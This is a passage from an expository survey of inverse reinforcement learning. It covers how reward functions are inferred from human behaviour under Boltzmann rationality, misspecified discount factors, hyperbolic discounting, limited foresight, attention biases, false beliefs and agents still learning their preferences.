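An AI assistant that offers to do the revising is a change of this sort. It would help Ana but take away the only part Ben enjoys. An assistant usually brings abilities that the person lacked while being observed, so the undetermined part of the reward function matters most when the assistant starts to help.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, an estimator that requires no inference at all:

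R̂(s, a) = log P(a | s)

The estimator takes the logarithm of how often the person does something and uses that as the reward. For Ana and Ben, this gives −0.40 for revising, −1.10 for submitting at once and 0 for submitting a revised paper. These rewards reproduce their behaviour perfectly, and they are a shaped version of the true reward function, with h set to the value of each state. Like the greedy pair in the cake example, the estimator treats whatever people do as what they enjoy doing. Its predictions fail once the world changes. If revised papers arrive too late to submit, Ana will revise only 12% of the time, because revising no longer leads to a submission, but the estimator still predicts 67%.

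Some predictions don't depend on which reward function the machine infers. With either of the two here, it would predict that if a journal paid both students a bonus worth 0.5 for submitting at once, their chance of revising would fall to 55%. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) on identifying such predictions.

### What economists and computer scientists add

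Economists often close the gap with an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward they take as known. With 10 states, this removes 10 unknowns and leaves 30 rewards to infer from 30 numbers, which is just enough. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of readers who follow serialised fiction one episode at a time. Setting the reward for quitting to zero let Lee and colleagues separate the appeal of the next episode from the prospect of later ones. They then predicted how readers would respond to different ways of charging.

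Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor does not make the model fit worse. Suppose quitting at a cliffhanger bothers readers. They will read on to avoid the annoyance, and a model that sets the value of quitting to zero will overestimate how much they like the next episode. The publisher would see the same sales either way, but would be wrong about whether cliffhangers make readers better off.

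Economists also tend to assume that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions. The observer can then measure how the world works and use the measurements in place of the person's beliefs. Economists often take the discount factor as known too, although Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that it can be determined from the data if beliefs are accurate and the rewards meet certain restrictions.

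An observer who knows the rewards can instead infer beliefs from behavior. Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied professional tennis players and assumed that winning a game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0. With the reward fixed and some limits on the form that beliefs could take, they could use the direction of each serve as evidence of what the players believed about their chances.

Watching someone in a second environment can replace an anchor. Bonuses and repayments that cancel in one environment usually don't cancel in another. For example, when revised papers come too late, Ana mostly stops revising and Ben carries on. In 2021 Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine a Boltzmann-rational agent's rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

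*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies which environments to pick when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Its method looks for the environment that would reveal the most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward function. In one test with simulated experts and 100 mazes, the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that they have no preference among the non-goal squares, which an expert walking straight to a goal never shows.

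In another of their tests, varying the environments mattered more than selecting them carefully. When ten environments all differed substantially, rewards learned by taking each in turn did almost as well in 1,000 new environments as rewards learned by careful selection. In both cases, the worst shortfall was about a sixth of that for rewards learned in a single environment. When the ten environments were equivalent, using more than one gave no advantage.

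Observing different people can also substitute for observing behavior in different environments. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that watching experts who plan over different horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount factors, but this helps only if the experts want the same things.

Nearly all of these additions are claims about psychology. The modeler has to assume that beliefs are accurate, that a reward next week counts for 95% of a reward today, or that a person feels nothing on quitting a story, and the choices the model is meant to explain cannot confirm these assumptions. Using two environments requires fewer assumptions about psychology, because how much the environments differ is a fact about the world. But it still assumes that the person wants the same things in both and understands both. Someone in their first week in a new town, for example,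 may turn left after work because they do not yet know that the bakery is on the right.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Machine learning researchers still use the Boltzmann formula. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses it and can learn from the raw images of Atari video games. The method estimates a probability distribution over many reward functions instead of a single one, so a machine could act cautiously where they differ. In the case of Ana and Ben, the machine could keep both possibilities open. But every reward function in the distribution is paired with the same Boltzmann planner, so the distribution does not represent uncertainty about the planner.

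An error in β does little harm, because behaviour determines only the product of β and the differences in value. If a person's β is 0.5 and the machine assumes 5, it will infer differences that are ten times too small but still rank all policies correctly. The choice of β mattered more for the student who always starts late, but only because that student's mistake was systematic and no value of β would have made the model right.

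The size of a preference can still matter, for example when a machine has to weigh one person's wants against another's. The result also depends on β being a single number. Someone who is careful about large decisions and careless about small ones has more than one β, and a machine that assumes a single value will mistake their carelessness for a lack of interest.

How many other errors are tolerable depends on what the machine must learn, as Skalse and Abate showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If it only has to identify the best policies, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones, whatever the exact probabilities. But a machine that cannot bring about the best policy also has to learn how the others compare. If it must rank every policy correctly, the model can be wrong only about β.

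The assumption that people always choose optimally is less robust and must be exactly right. A perfect chooser's behavior shows which option is best, but not whether the second-best is nearly as good or far worse. A Boltzmann-rational person's occasional mistakes are useful because they show how much the options differ in value. Even the broader result doesn't cover the late-starting student, because the action they take most often is not the best one.

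Requiring every policy to be ranked exactly right is strict, and a nearly correct ranking would usually do. To study this, Skalse and Abate needed a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. The numerical distance between the rewards does not work, because it doesn't track how much the ranking of policies changes. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but leaves the ranking the same, while a change as small as 0.001 to −0.001 in one reward can reverse it.

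Their 2024 paper uses a measure called the *STARC distance*, which compares two reward functions after removing everything that makes no difference to how they rank policies. For each function, it takes all the versions that differ only by shaping or by moving reward between outcomes, picks the one with the smallest numbers, and rescales it to a standard size. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between the two results. It is 0 if the functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost any two functions picked at random, so a machine with an error of 0.5 has done about as well as guessing. If the distance between the inferred and true rewards is small, a machine that improves its policy according to the inferred rewards is guaranteed not to do much harm according to the true ones, relative to the most that the person could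 gain or lose.

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. Their second paper proves that this is not guaranteed, a result they call "rather surprising". If the machine's discount factor differs at all from the person's, and actions affect what happens next, the machine cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. This applies to the optimal and Boltzmann planners and to any other planner that ignores shaping.

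For example, a machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 cannot tell Ana's and Ben's reward functions apart, and doesn't need to, since revising is best under both. If the right figure is 0.95, revising is still best for Ana, but Ben should now submit at once, because the repayment no longer matches the bonus. A smaller error can have the same effect if the bonus is larger. A bonus of 1,000 is enough when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.901. Someone who gets 899 from revising and −997 from submitting afterwards would look just like Ana at 0.9, but should submit at once at 0.901.

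Nobody knows a person's discount factor precisely. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. If someone discounts hyperbolically, so that rewards lose value fastest over the first short delay, no single discount factor would be correct for the machine to use.

An error about the consequences of actions is just as damaging in theory. Suppose a commuter takes a road that is assumed to jam one day in ten. The commuter's reward may be 1 for every trip, or it may be 2 for a clear road and −8 for a jam. Both average 1, so the commuter would behave the same way under either. If the road actually jams one day in five, the averages are 1 and 0. Skalse and Abate prove that any error of this kind, even in a single transition, again rules out a guarantee below 0.5. They also describe a grid on which two reward functions agree completely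 if the ground is slippery and are exact opposites if it is not.

A third theorem covers every continuous planner, meaning one whose policy changes only slightly when the rewards change slightly, as the Boltzmann planner's does. For any such planner, there are reward functions that rank policies in nearly opposite orders but lead to almost the same behaviour. With β at 1, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee will choose it 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 less will choose it 49.75%. A model that is off by half a percentage point, for whatever reason, could therefore get the preference backwards.

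This error may do little harm if the person is nearly indifferent, since someone who barely prefers tea loses little by getting coffee. The STARC distance counts the error as a complete reversal because it rescales every reward function to the same size. But near-random choices could also come from someone with strong preferences and a very low β, and behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Even when a person is far from indifferent, small differences in behaviour can accompany large differences in value. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person spends 99 boring days working towards an important goal, and a model that mistakes the goal is wrong about only one day in a hundred.

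The machine may also be wrong about which options were available. Suppose the student who always starts papers four weeks before the deadline receives the assignment only then. Their late start is no evidence that they prefer starting late, because they could not have started earlier. A machine that assumes they could have started at six weeks will soon infer with near certainty that they prefer starting late. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors of this kind and, in Skalse and Abate's summary, found that the results can sometimes be catastrophic. A more accurate account of human irrationality would not help in the student's case, since they did nothing irrational.

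### Why other researchers are more hopeful

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had asked much the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) and reached a more encouraging answer. They too begin with a failure, showing how to construct, for any set of observed actions, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model expects but whose true reward function is very far from the one the machine infers.

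In Hong and colleagues' example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the machine observes a single choice. The person is Boltzmann-rational unless they have one extreme kind of preference, in which case they are a billion times more drawn than they should be to a tiny range around the number the machine observed. The range can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the one observation is overwhelming evidence of the extreme preference, and the machine does not treat it as such. The researchers consider such a person very unlikely, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the data.

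They then prove that the error stays in proportion if the model meets a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as some reward increases must not become more attractive again as that reward increases further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead them to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the real and assumed policies

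The divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person, on average, in the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the assumed rewards move away from the best-fitting ones. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so work on better models of people should be worthwhile.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence when the discount factor or the person's beliefs about the world are wrong. These limits are also proportional to the size of the mistake, but they can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.89, the formula allows a divergence of up to about 7.3. By comparison, the divergence between someone who always takes the same action and a model that expects all four equally often is only 1.4. The limit shrinks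 as the model gets better, but in a case like this it does not guarantee that the inferred rewards will be close to the truth.

Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could take a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground for a larger one. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about the future. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

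Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour and treated this imitation as the true human policy. They gave the machine a series of models of the player, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the machine inferred what the players were trying to do.

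The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues measure the numerical distance between rewards, under which 0.001 and −0.001 are practically the same, and they limit the average error over the data that a person is likely to produce. Skalse and Abate measure differences in how the rewards rank policies, and they require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, so a single strange case like Ben is enough to defeat it.

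The most important difference may be that Hong and colleagues assume the data identify a unique reward function. They say they treat the question of what data can identify as separate from the question of how much a wrong model matters. For Skalse and Abate, the two questions are closely connected, because a wrong discount factor causes errors through reward functions that the data cannot distinguish. Strong log-concavity also rules out this ambiguity. If the machine can move from Ana's rewards to Ben's without changing the predicted behaviour, the probability of the data stays the same along the way, so c cannot be greater than zero.

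The experiments also left little ambiguity about the reward function. The machine had to infer only how much the larger reward was worth in the grid worlds and where the pad was in Lunar Lander, because it was given the rest. A designer can reasonably supply that much for a task like landing a spacecraft, but doing so for a person's values in general would require already knowing most of what the machine is meant to learn.

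### Which reward functions could the machine rule out?

Some of the guarantees might hold if the set of possible reward functions were narrower. Skalse and Abate (2023) give the example of a person who gets a reward from only one step, such as submitting the revised paper, though few people care about only one thing. For such a person, an error in the discount factor doesn't affect the choice of the best policy, because they have nothing to trade off against that step.

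A limit on the size of rewards would not be enough. Dividing the rewards of 899 and −997, along with the 1 for submitting at once, by a thousand would make them all small without changing the ranking of policies. Such a person is implausible because they have enormous feelings about two consecutive steps that almost exactly cancel. An observer could exclude people like that by assuming that strong feelings seldom cancel so neatly, and a small error in the discount factor would then have only a small effect. The assumption is probably right most of the time, but it is a further claim about psychology, and some people love making things that they hate to part with.

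Simplicity may be more useful here than it was when the planner was unknown. The degenerate pairs relied on swapping in a different planner, which is impossible once the planner is fixed as Boltzmann-rational. The reward function log P(a | s) has to contain the person's whole policy, while a description of a few wants could be much shorter. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward function is probably simple, and the machine looks for a simple one, a guarantee that covers only simple reward functions is enough. They do not show that limiting the search to simple reward functions rules out the troublesome pairs of rewards, and Ana's and Ben's, for example, take about equally long to write down.

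Some newer work doesn't try to specify exactly how people make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy. The machine keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit, so each new person can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set approaches the right one if some mixture of the people's behaviour comes close to the ideal, or if a varied enough group rules out the wrong candidates, even if none of its members is near the ideal. They also construct cases in which their method's error becomes arbitrarily small, while the error of methods based on Boltzmann-like noise or on ranking the demonstrators never falls below a fixed amount.

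This approach doesn't need a formula for mistakes, but its limits must be right. The student for whom an early start is worth 2 and a late one 1 always starts late, so their shortfall is 1. If the machine is given a limit of 0.5, it will discard the student's true reward function. If the limit is 1, it will keep the true reward function, but also every reward function under which starting late is better. It could rule those out if a second student, who wants the same things and is known to make no mistakes, started early. A reward function that values everything equally fits any limits, because nobody can fall short of it, so Kim and colleagues have to add rules to exclude it.

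Villin and colleagues report a related result for people observed in several environments. If the expert does not quite fit the model, for instance because the model uses the wrong β, their guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. This error may be small for a skilled operator showing a robot what to do, but it could be large for the student who misses every deadline. Calculating its size for the student would require already knowing what the student wanted.

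## How do limited foresight, limited attention and false beliefs change the inference?

The student who misses every deadline makes the same mistake each time, so a good model of the student should describe the mistake instead of treating it as noise. The usual way to do this is to keep the Boltzmann formula and change the values that go into it. For a person without limits, the value of an action is

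Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E averages over the states that might come next. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, change one part of this formula at a time. For example, a short-sighted person stops adding up rewards after a few steps, and an optimist exaggerates the chances of good outcomes in the average. Such a person does what looks best by their own calculation, and an observer has to run the same calculation backwards to recover R.

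### Buying a gym membership and going home

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person at the door of a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. The person can also go home, which is worth 0, either from the door or once inside. They discount *hyperbolically*, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. At the door, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth

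−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person is inside, the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

The person has learned nothing about gyms in between. Stepping inside doubled the weight of the exercise, from a half to one, but raised the weight of the benefits only from a third to a half. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed factor γ for each step of delay, so getting one step closer increases the weight of every remaining reward by the same proportion, and the ranking of plans stays the same. Strotz showed in 1955 that no other kind of discounting has this property.

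What a hyperbolic discounter does at the gym depends on whether they foresee their change of mind:

| Planner | At the door | Once inside | Total reward, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: expects to stick to the plan, but makes a new one at each step | Buys | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated: predicts the change of mind | Goes home | Would go home | 0 |
| Resolute: carries out the plan made at the door | Buys | Exercises | 13 |

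Suppose an observer watches the naive person and assumes that they discount exponentially. The person goes home from inside the gym, so the observer infers that exercising and its benefits are together worth less than 0 to them. An exponential discounter would have known this at the door and would not have bought the membership in order to exercise. The purchase led only to going home, which is worth 0, so the observer must conclude that the person either enjoys buying memberships or finds going home more pleasant as a member.

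With β at 1, the naive person buys a membership 73% of the time and, once inside the gym, exercises 27% of the time. The observer infers that buying is worth 1, when it is worth −1, and that exercising and its benefits are together worth −1. With γ at 0.9, exercising and its benefits are actually worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11. A helper that acted on these inferences would sign the person up for more gyms and steer them away from exercising.

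The observer would misjudge the sophisticated person too. This person would gladly sign a contract at the gym door that forced them to exercise, but because they never go in, they appear not to care about fitness.

### Is it enough to know how the person discounts?

Suppose the observer now knows that the person is naive, discounts by 1/(1 + t) and has a β of 1. The true rewards of −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits fit the behaviour, but so do rewards of 1, −1 and 0. Both sets predict that the person will buy 73% of the time and, after buying, exercise 27% of the time. Someone who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would do best to buy and exercise under the first set, but to buy and go home under the second. The correct model no longer rules out the true rewards, as the exponential model did, but the observer still cannot tell from the behaviour which set is true.

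Skalse and Abate prove that this happens for naive, sophisticated and resolute planners in nearly any environment where actions affect what happens next and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. If the person's discount for the first step differs from γ, then for every reward function there is another that leads to exactly the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting with γ. More data of the same kind would not help, even though the observer's model of the person is exactly right. If the discount for the first step equals γ, the problem still arises in some environments unless the person discounts exponentially throughout.

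The ambiguity does not affect predictions, but it matters if a helper is meant to correct for the person's impatience, because the helper must then discount differently from the person.

Changing the environment can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the gym sold only memberships with a compulsory first session. At the door, this offer is still worth 1 under the true rewards, so the person would accept it 73% of the time. Under the other rewards, it is worth 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so they would accept it 62% of the time.

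### Inferring temptation and ignorance along with preferences

An observer will not usually know in advance how someone discounts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers this together with the person's preferences and beliefs. It considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe about their surroundings, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated. It then applies Bayes' rule:

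P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

A reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means a more impatient person. The naive and sophisticated types differ only in how they predict their later choices. A naive person predicts a choice three steps from now using the discounts they apply today, while a sophisticated person uses the discounts that will apply when they make the choice.

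In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but goes into a donut shop on the way. An identical donut shop was closer to where she started, so she should have gone there if she had wanted donuts all along, or kept walking if she preferred the cafe. Assuming that Alice knows the area, the program infers that her choices are either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than the donut shop, or she would not have set out for it, but her preference must be too weak for her to resist the donuts as she passes. Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

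If Alice and Beth may not know the area, their behavior has other possible explanations. Alice may not have known about the closer donut shop. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop on her route without knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw similar conclusions. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker was well informed, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second experiment, participants without this background explained the walks in their own words, 31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's. The program's three most plausible kinds of explanation for each walk matched the participants', but mistaken beliefs and simple preferences now ranked above temptation.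 Whether an observer sees weakness of will in someone's behavior can therefore depend on what the observer assumes that person knows.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the donut shop twice and the cafe once. Of these people, 54% inferred that the person preferred the cafe, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. The 54% figure has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. The result is decent evidence that people do more than count choices, but weak evidence that they usually recognize when temptation has led someone to choose against their preference.

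Agreement with human judgement is also a limited test, because people and the program may make the same mistake about Alice. Evans and colleagues called for another standard. If Alice likes that donut shop, a helper that models her as naive will steer her away from it for her own good.

### When people do not look far enough ahead

Hyperbolic discounting makes distant rewards count for less. Someone with a limited planning horizon ignores rewards beyond it, because they don't work out consequences that far ahead. In the simplest model of a limited horizon, rewards within n steps have a weight of 1 and later rewards have a weight of 0.

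*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the horizon as a limit on computation. In one example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when that star is easy to find, but goes to the blue star when finding the orange one takes more searching, even though the orange star is no farther away than before. A Boltzmann model cannot explain this switch because it accounts only for the value of each star, not for the difficulty of working out the route.

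Their model gives each agent a budget b, which is how long it can search before it must act. The observer does not know b, so the model sums over the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

Many planning methods improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time. One long run of such a method also produces the answers for all the shorter runs, so each budget doesn't need a separate calculation.

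Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on simulated agents that searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze. The model predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered their budgets almost perfectly. But conditions were ideal, because the agents searched in exactly the way the model assumed. For human chess players, it predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for the best earlier method, which also modelled players as searching. Inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and for players who faced stronger opponents or had more time, which suggests that the budget measures something real. However, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so the chess experiment tested the model of planning but not the inference of values.

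People may also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, train several planners that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps. Each planner relies on a learned estimate for everything beyond its horizon. The model then mixes the planners according to the situation:

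P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) × P(a | s, h)

where h is the number of steps. Kim and colleagues applied this to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, and tested it on episodes that they had not used for training:

| Model | Actions predicted, road crossing | Actions predicted, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
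| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary clearly improved predictions of people's behavior, although imitation was better still. The inferred rewards changed much less. On average, their correlation with the rewards from standard IRL was about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Correlations between two training runs of the same method were only slightly higher, at about 0.80 to 0.85 for the road crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for the highway. The study cannot show which method's rewards are closer to the truth, because nobody knows the participants' real rewards.

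It is also unclear whether h measures foresight. People whose inferred foresight varied more between situations reported less anxiety, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant after controlling for their task scores. More impulsive people's inferred foresight shortened more near cars when crossing the road, but this result was not significant. It also lengthened more on the highway, but there the measure varied a lot between training runs.

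Wrong assumptions about how far ahead a person looks can be harmful. Suppose someone takes a small nearby reward because they never noticed a larger one further away. An observer who assumes unlimited foresight will conclude that they don't want the larger one. But if the person noticed the larger reward and preferred the smaller one, an observer who assumes limited foresight may send them on a long walk for something they don't want.

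### What if the person did not notice?

A driver with good foresight may still skid because they paid no attention to the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver forms a simplified picture of the road, C, which contains only some of the objects on it. The driver then plans perfectly for the road in the picture. The value of a picture is

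value of C = V(s, π_C) − number of objects in C

where π_C is the best policy for the simplified road and V measures how well it works on the real one. A parked car that nobody could hit is not worth including, but a car in the passing lane usually is. Drivers may also have attentional biases, for instance because they learned to drive somewhere without ice, so the model adds a bias term:

P(C | s) ∝ exp(value of C + bias towards C)

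The observer infers the biases by adding up the probability of the driver's actions over all the mental pictures the driver might have had.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated drivers on a grid where reaching the goal is worth 100, hitting a traffic cone −10 and hitting a parked car −100. A car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. Drivers with a moderate bias against noticing ice crossed one patch but avoided a more dangerous one, while those with a strong bias crossed both. They then simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover the biases from 125 trips each. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that almost any driver will pay attention to it, which means the driving reveals little about the bias.

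Standard IRL could not reproduce this behaviour by changing the rewards. In one scenario, a driver who tended to ignore ice crossed two patches about equally often. The researchers gave an IRL program the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, add noise and change the discount factor. In its best fit, the driver mostly used the first patch, avoided the second and sometimes missed the goal. So when the model of the planner is wrong, there is not always a reward function that predicts the behaviour well. When there isn't, the poor fit is at least a sign to the observer that the model is wrong.

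The method also worked in a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Banerjee and colleagues recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. But in all of these experiments they gave the program the true rewards and had it infer the biases. A machine learning someone's values has to infer the rewards as well. If a driver saw the ice and decided to take the risk, the program would infer that they had not noticed the ice. The experiments also simulated the drivers with the same model that the program used to infer their biases, and the drivers formed their picture of the road only once per trip.

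### When people are wrong about how the world works

People may notice everything relevant and still be wrong about what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, replace the real chances of moving between states with the chances the person believes in, T̂:

Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The person's actions may look foolish in the real world but sensible in the world they think they are in.

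To learn T̂, the observer first watches the person do tasks whose rewards it already knows. One task is not enough, because the observer could explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. Adding tasks with different goals rules out more of these explanations, because the same beliefs must explain the person's actions in every task. The observer can then use the learned beliefs to infer unknown rewards in new tasks.

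Reddy and colleagues tested this on a grid of 49 squares with simulated users who were confused about their controls and might, for example, press "left" and move down. A standard IRL program that assumed the user understood the controls failed to learn the rewards, but one that first learned the user's beliefs succeeded. A third program, which tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, which Reddy and colleagues cite, helps explain why learning both at once is so hard. The beliefs were much easier to learn when the controls were scrambled the same way everywhere than when the confusion differed from square to square.

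They then recorded 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. The researchers built an assistant that worked out where a player expected each action to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully much more often. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

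This is good evidence that the model is useful for helping people land a spacecraft. It is weaker evidence about what those people believed, because a player who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly may also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know how the world works but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to calculate with. The assistant can ignore this difference, but a teacher who wants to correct the player's beliefs needs to know which explanation is right.

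The method also depends on the observer being right about the rewards in the first set of tasks. If some players enjoyed crashing, the observer would attribute their crashes to a false belief about gravity. It would then interpret their later actions as if they held that belief.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The methods so far assume that a person's beliefs about the rewards are correct and do not change. But someone may watch comedies and documentaries for a while before discovering that they prefer thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from the choices a person makes while still learning what they like. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoys them.

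A *no-regret* learner is one whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's most recent choice is the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's.

However, the observer cannot recover the rest of the reward function. Suppose someone watches only thrillers. They may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or they may enjoy all films equally. They have no regret in either case, so the observer cannot tell from even an endless record of their choices how they would feel about a comedy. A film service would need to know this once it had no more thrillers to offer.

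More is possible if the learner is Boltzmann-rational. At each step t, this person has an estimate R̂ₜ of how much they will enjoy each option, and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(β × R̂ₜ). The estimates get closer to the truth over time, but the person never stops choosing worse options occasionally. The observer can count how often they choose each option and calculate

R(a) = (1/β) × (log share of a − average log share) + constant

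If someone with a β of 1 chooses thrillers 50% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 20%, the rewards of the three genres are about 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44 relative to their average. The person's early, ill-informed choices distort these shares, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error still shrinks towards zero if the person learns quickly enough. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely chooses some option. When choices also affect what happens later, the observer recovers the total value of each action, Q, up to a constant in each state, rather than the reward itself.

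Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that real people are not perfectly Boltzmann-rational either. The no-regret assumption can also fail, as it does for the student who starts every paper late and never improves. An observer who assumed the student was learning from experience would take the most recent late start as evidence that starting late is best.

### A known bias can reveal more than perfect rationality

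A person who sometimes chooses worse options reveals more about their preferences than one who always chooses the best option. Chan and colleagues found that systematic mistakes can also reveal more. In one of their examples, a driver approaches two other cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead will merge between them, whether or not they like to go fast. A short-sighted driver will also merge if they don't care much about speed, but will leave the road to try to overtake if they do. An observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can therefore learn something about their taste for speed, which the far-sighted driver's choice would not reveal.

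Chan and colleagues simulated a driver with four possible reward functions. When the driver planned three steps ahead, watching them removed about half of the observer's initial uncertainty about the rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it removed almost none. They also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small, randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, at least one strength of the bias made the behaviour more informative than rational behaviour, provided the observer had enough data and knew the bias exactly. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. They also prove that in some environments, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while some irrational behaviour reveals it completely.

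Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they show a robot what to do. This might work for a parking manoeuvre, but people would have to imitate the bias exactly as the robot models it, and Chan and colleagues did not test the idea on real people.

The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues used a Boltzmann model for people with systematic biases, the inferences could be worse than the observer's initial guesses. But knowing the type of bias, without its strength, was often enough. An observer could even treat a short horizon as a low discount factor, or the reverse, and still do better than with the Boltzmann model.

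Chan and colleagues' results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof about errors in the discount factor. The proof covers every possible reward function, while Chan and colleagues' simulated people had rewards from a short list. Their results are encouraging for machines that start with a roughly accurate list of what people might want.

### Can the limits be derived instead of assumed?

Each of these models needs someone to decide which limit to include. *Resource rationality* is an attempt to derive the limits from the cost of thinking. It develops the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which is choosing as well as limited time, memory, attention and computation allow. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives a formula for how well a heuristic h, a simple way of deciding, suits a particular brain and environment:

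resource rationality of h = expected utility of the result − expected cost of computing it

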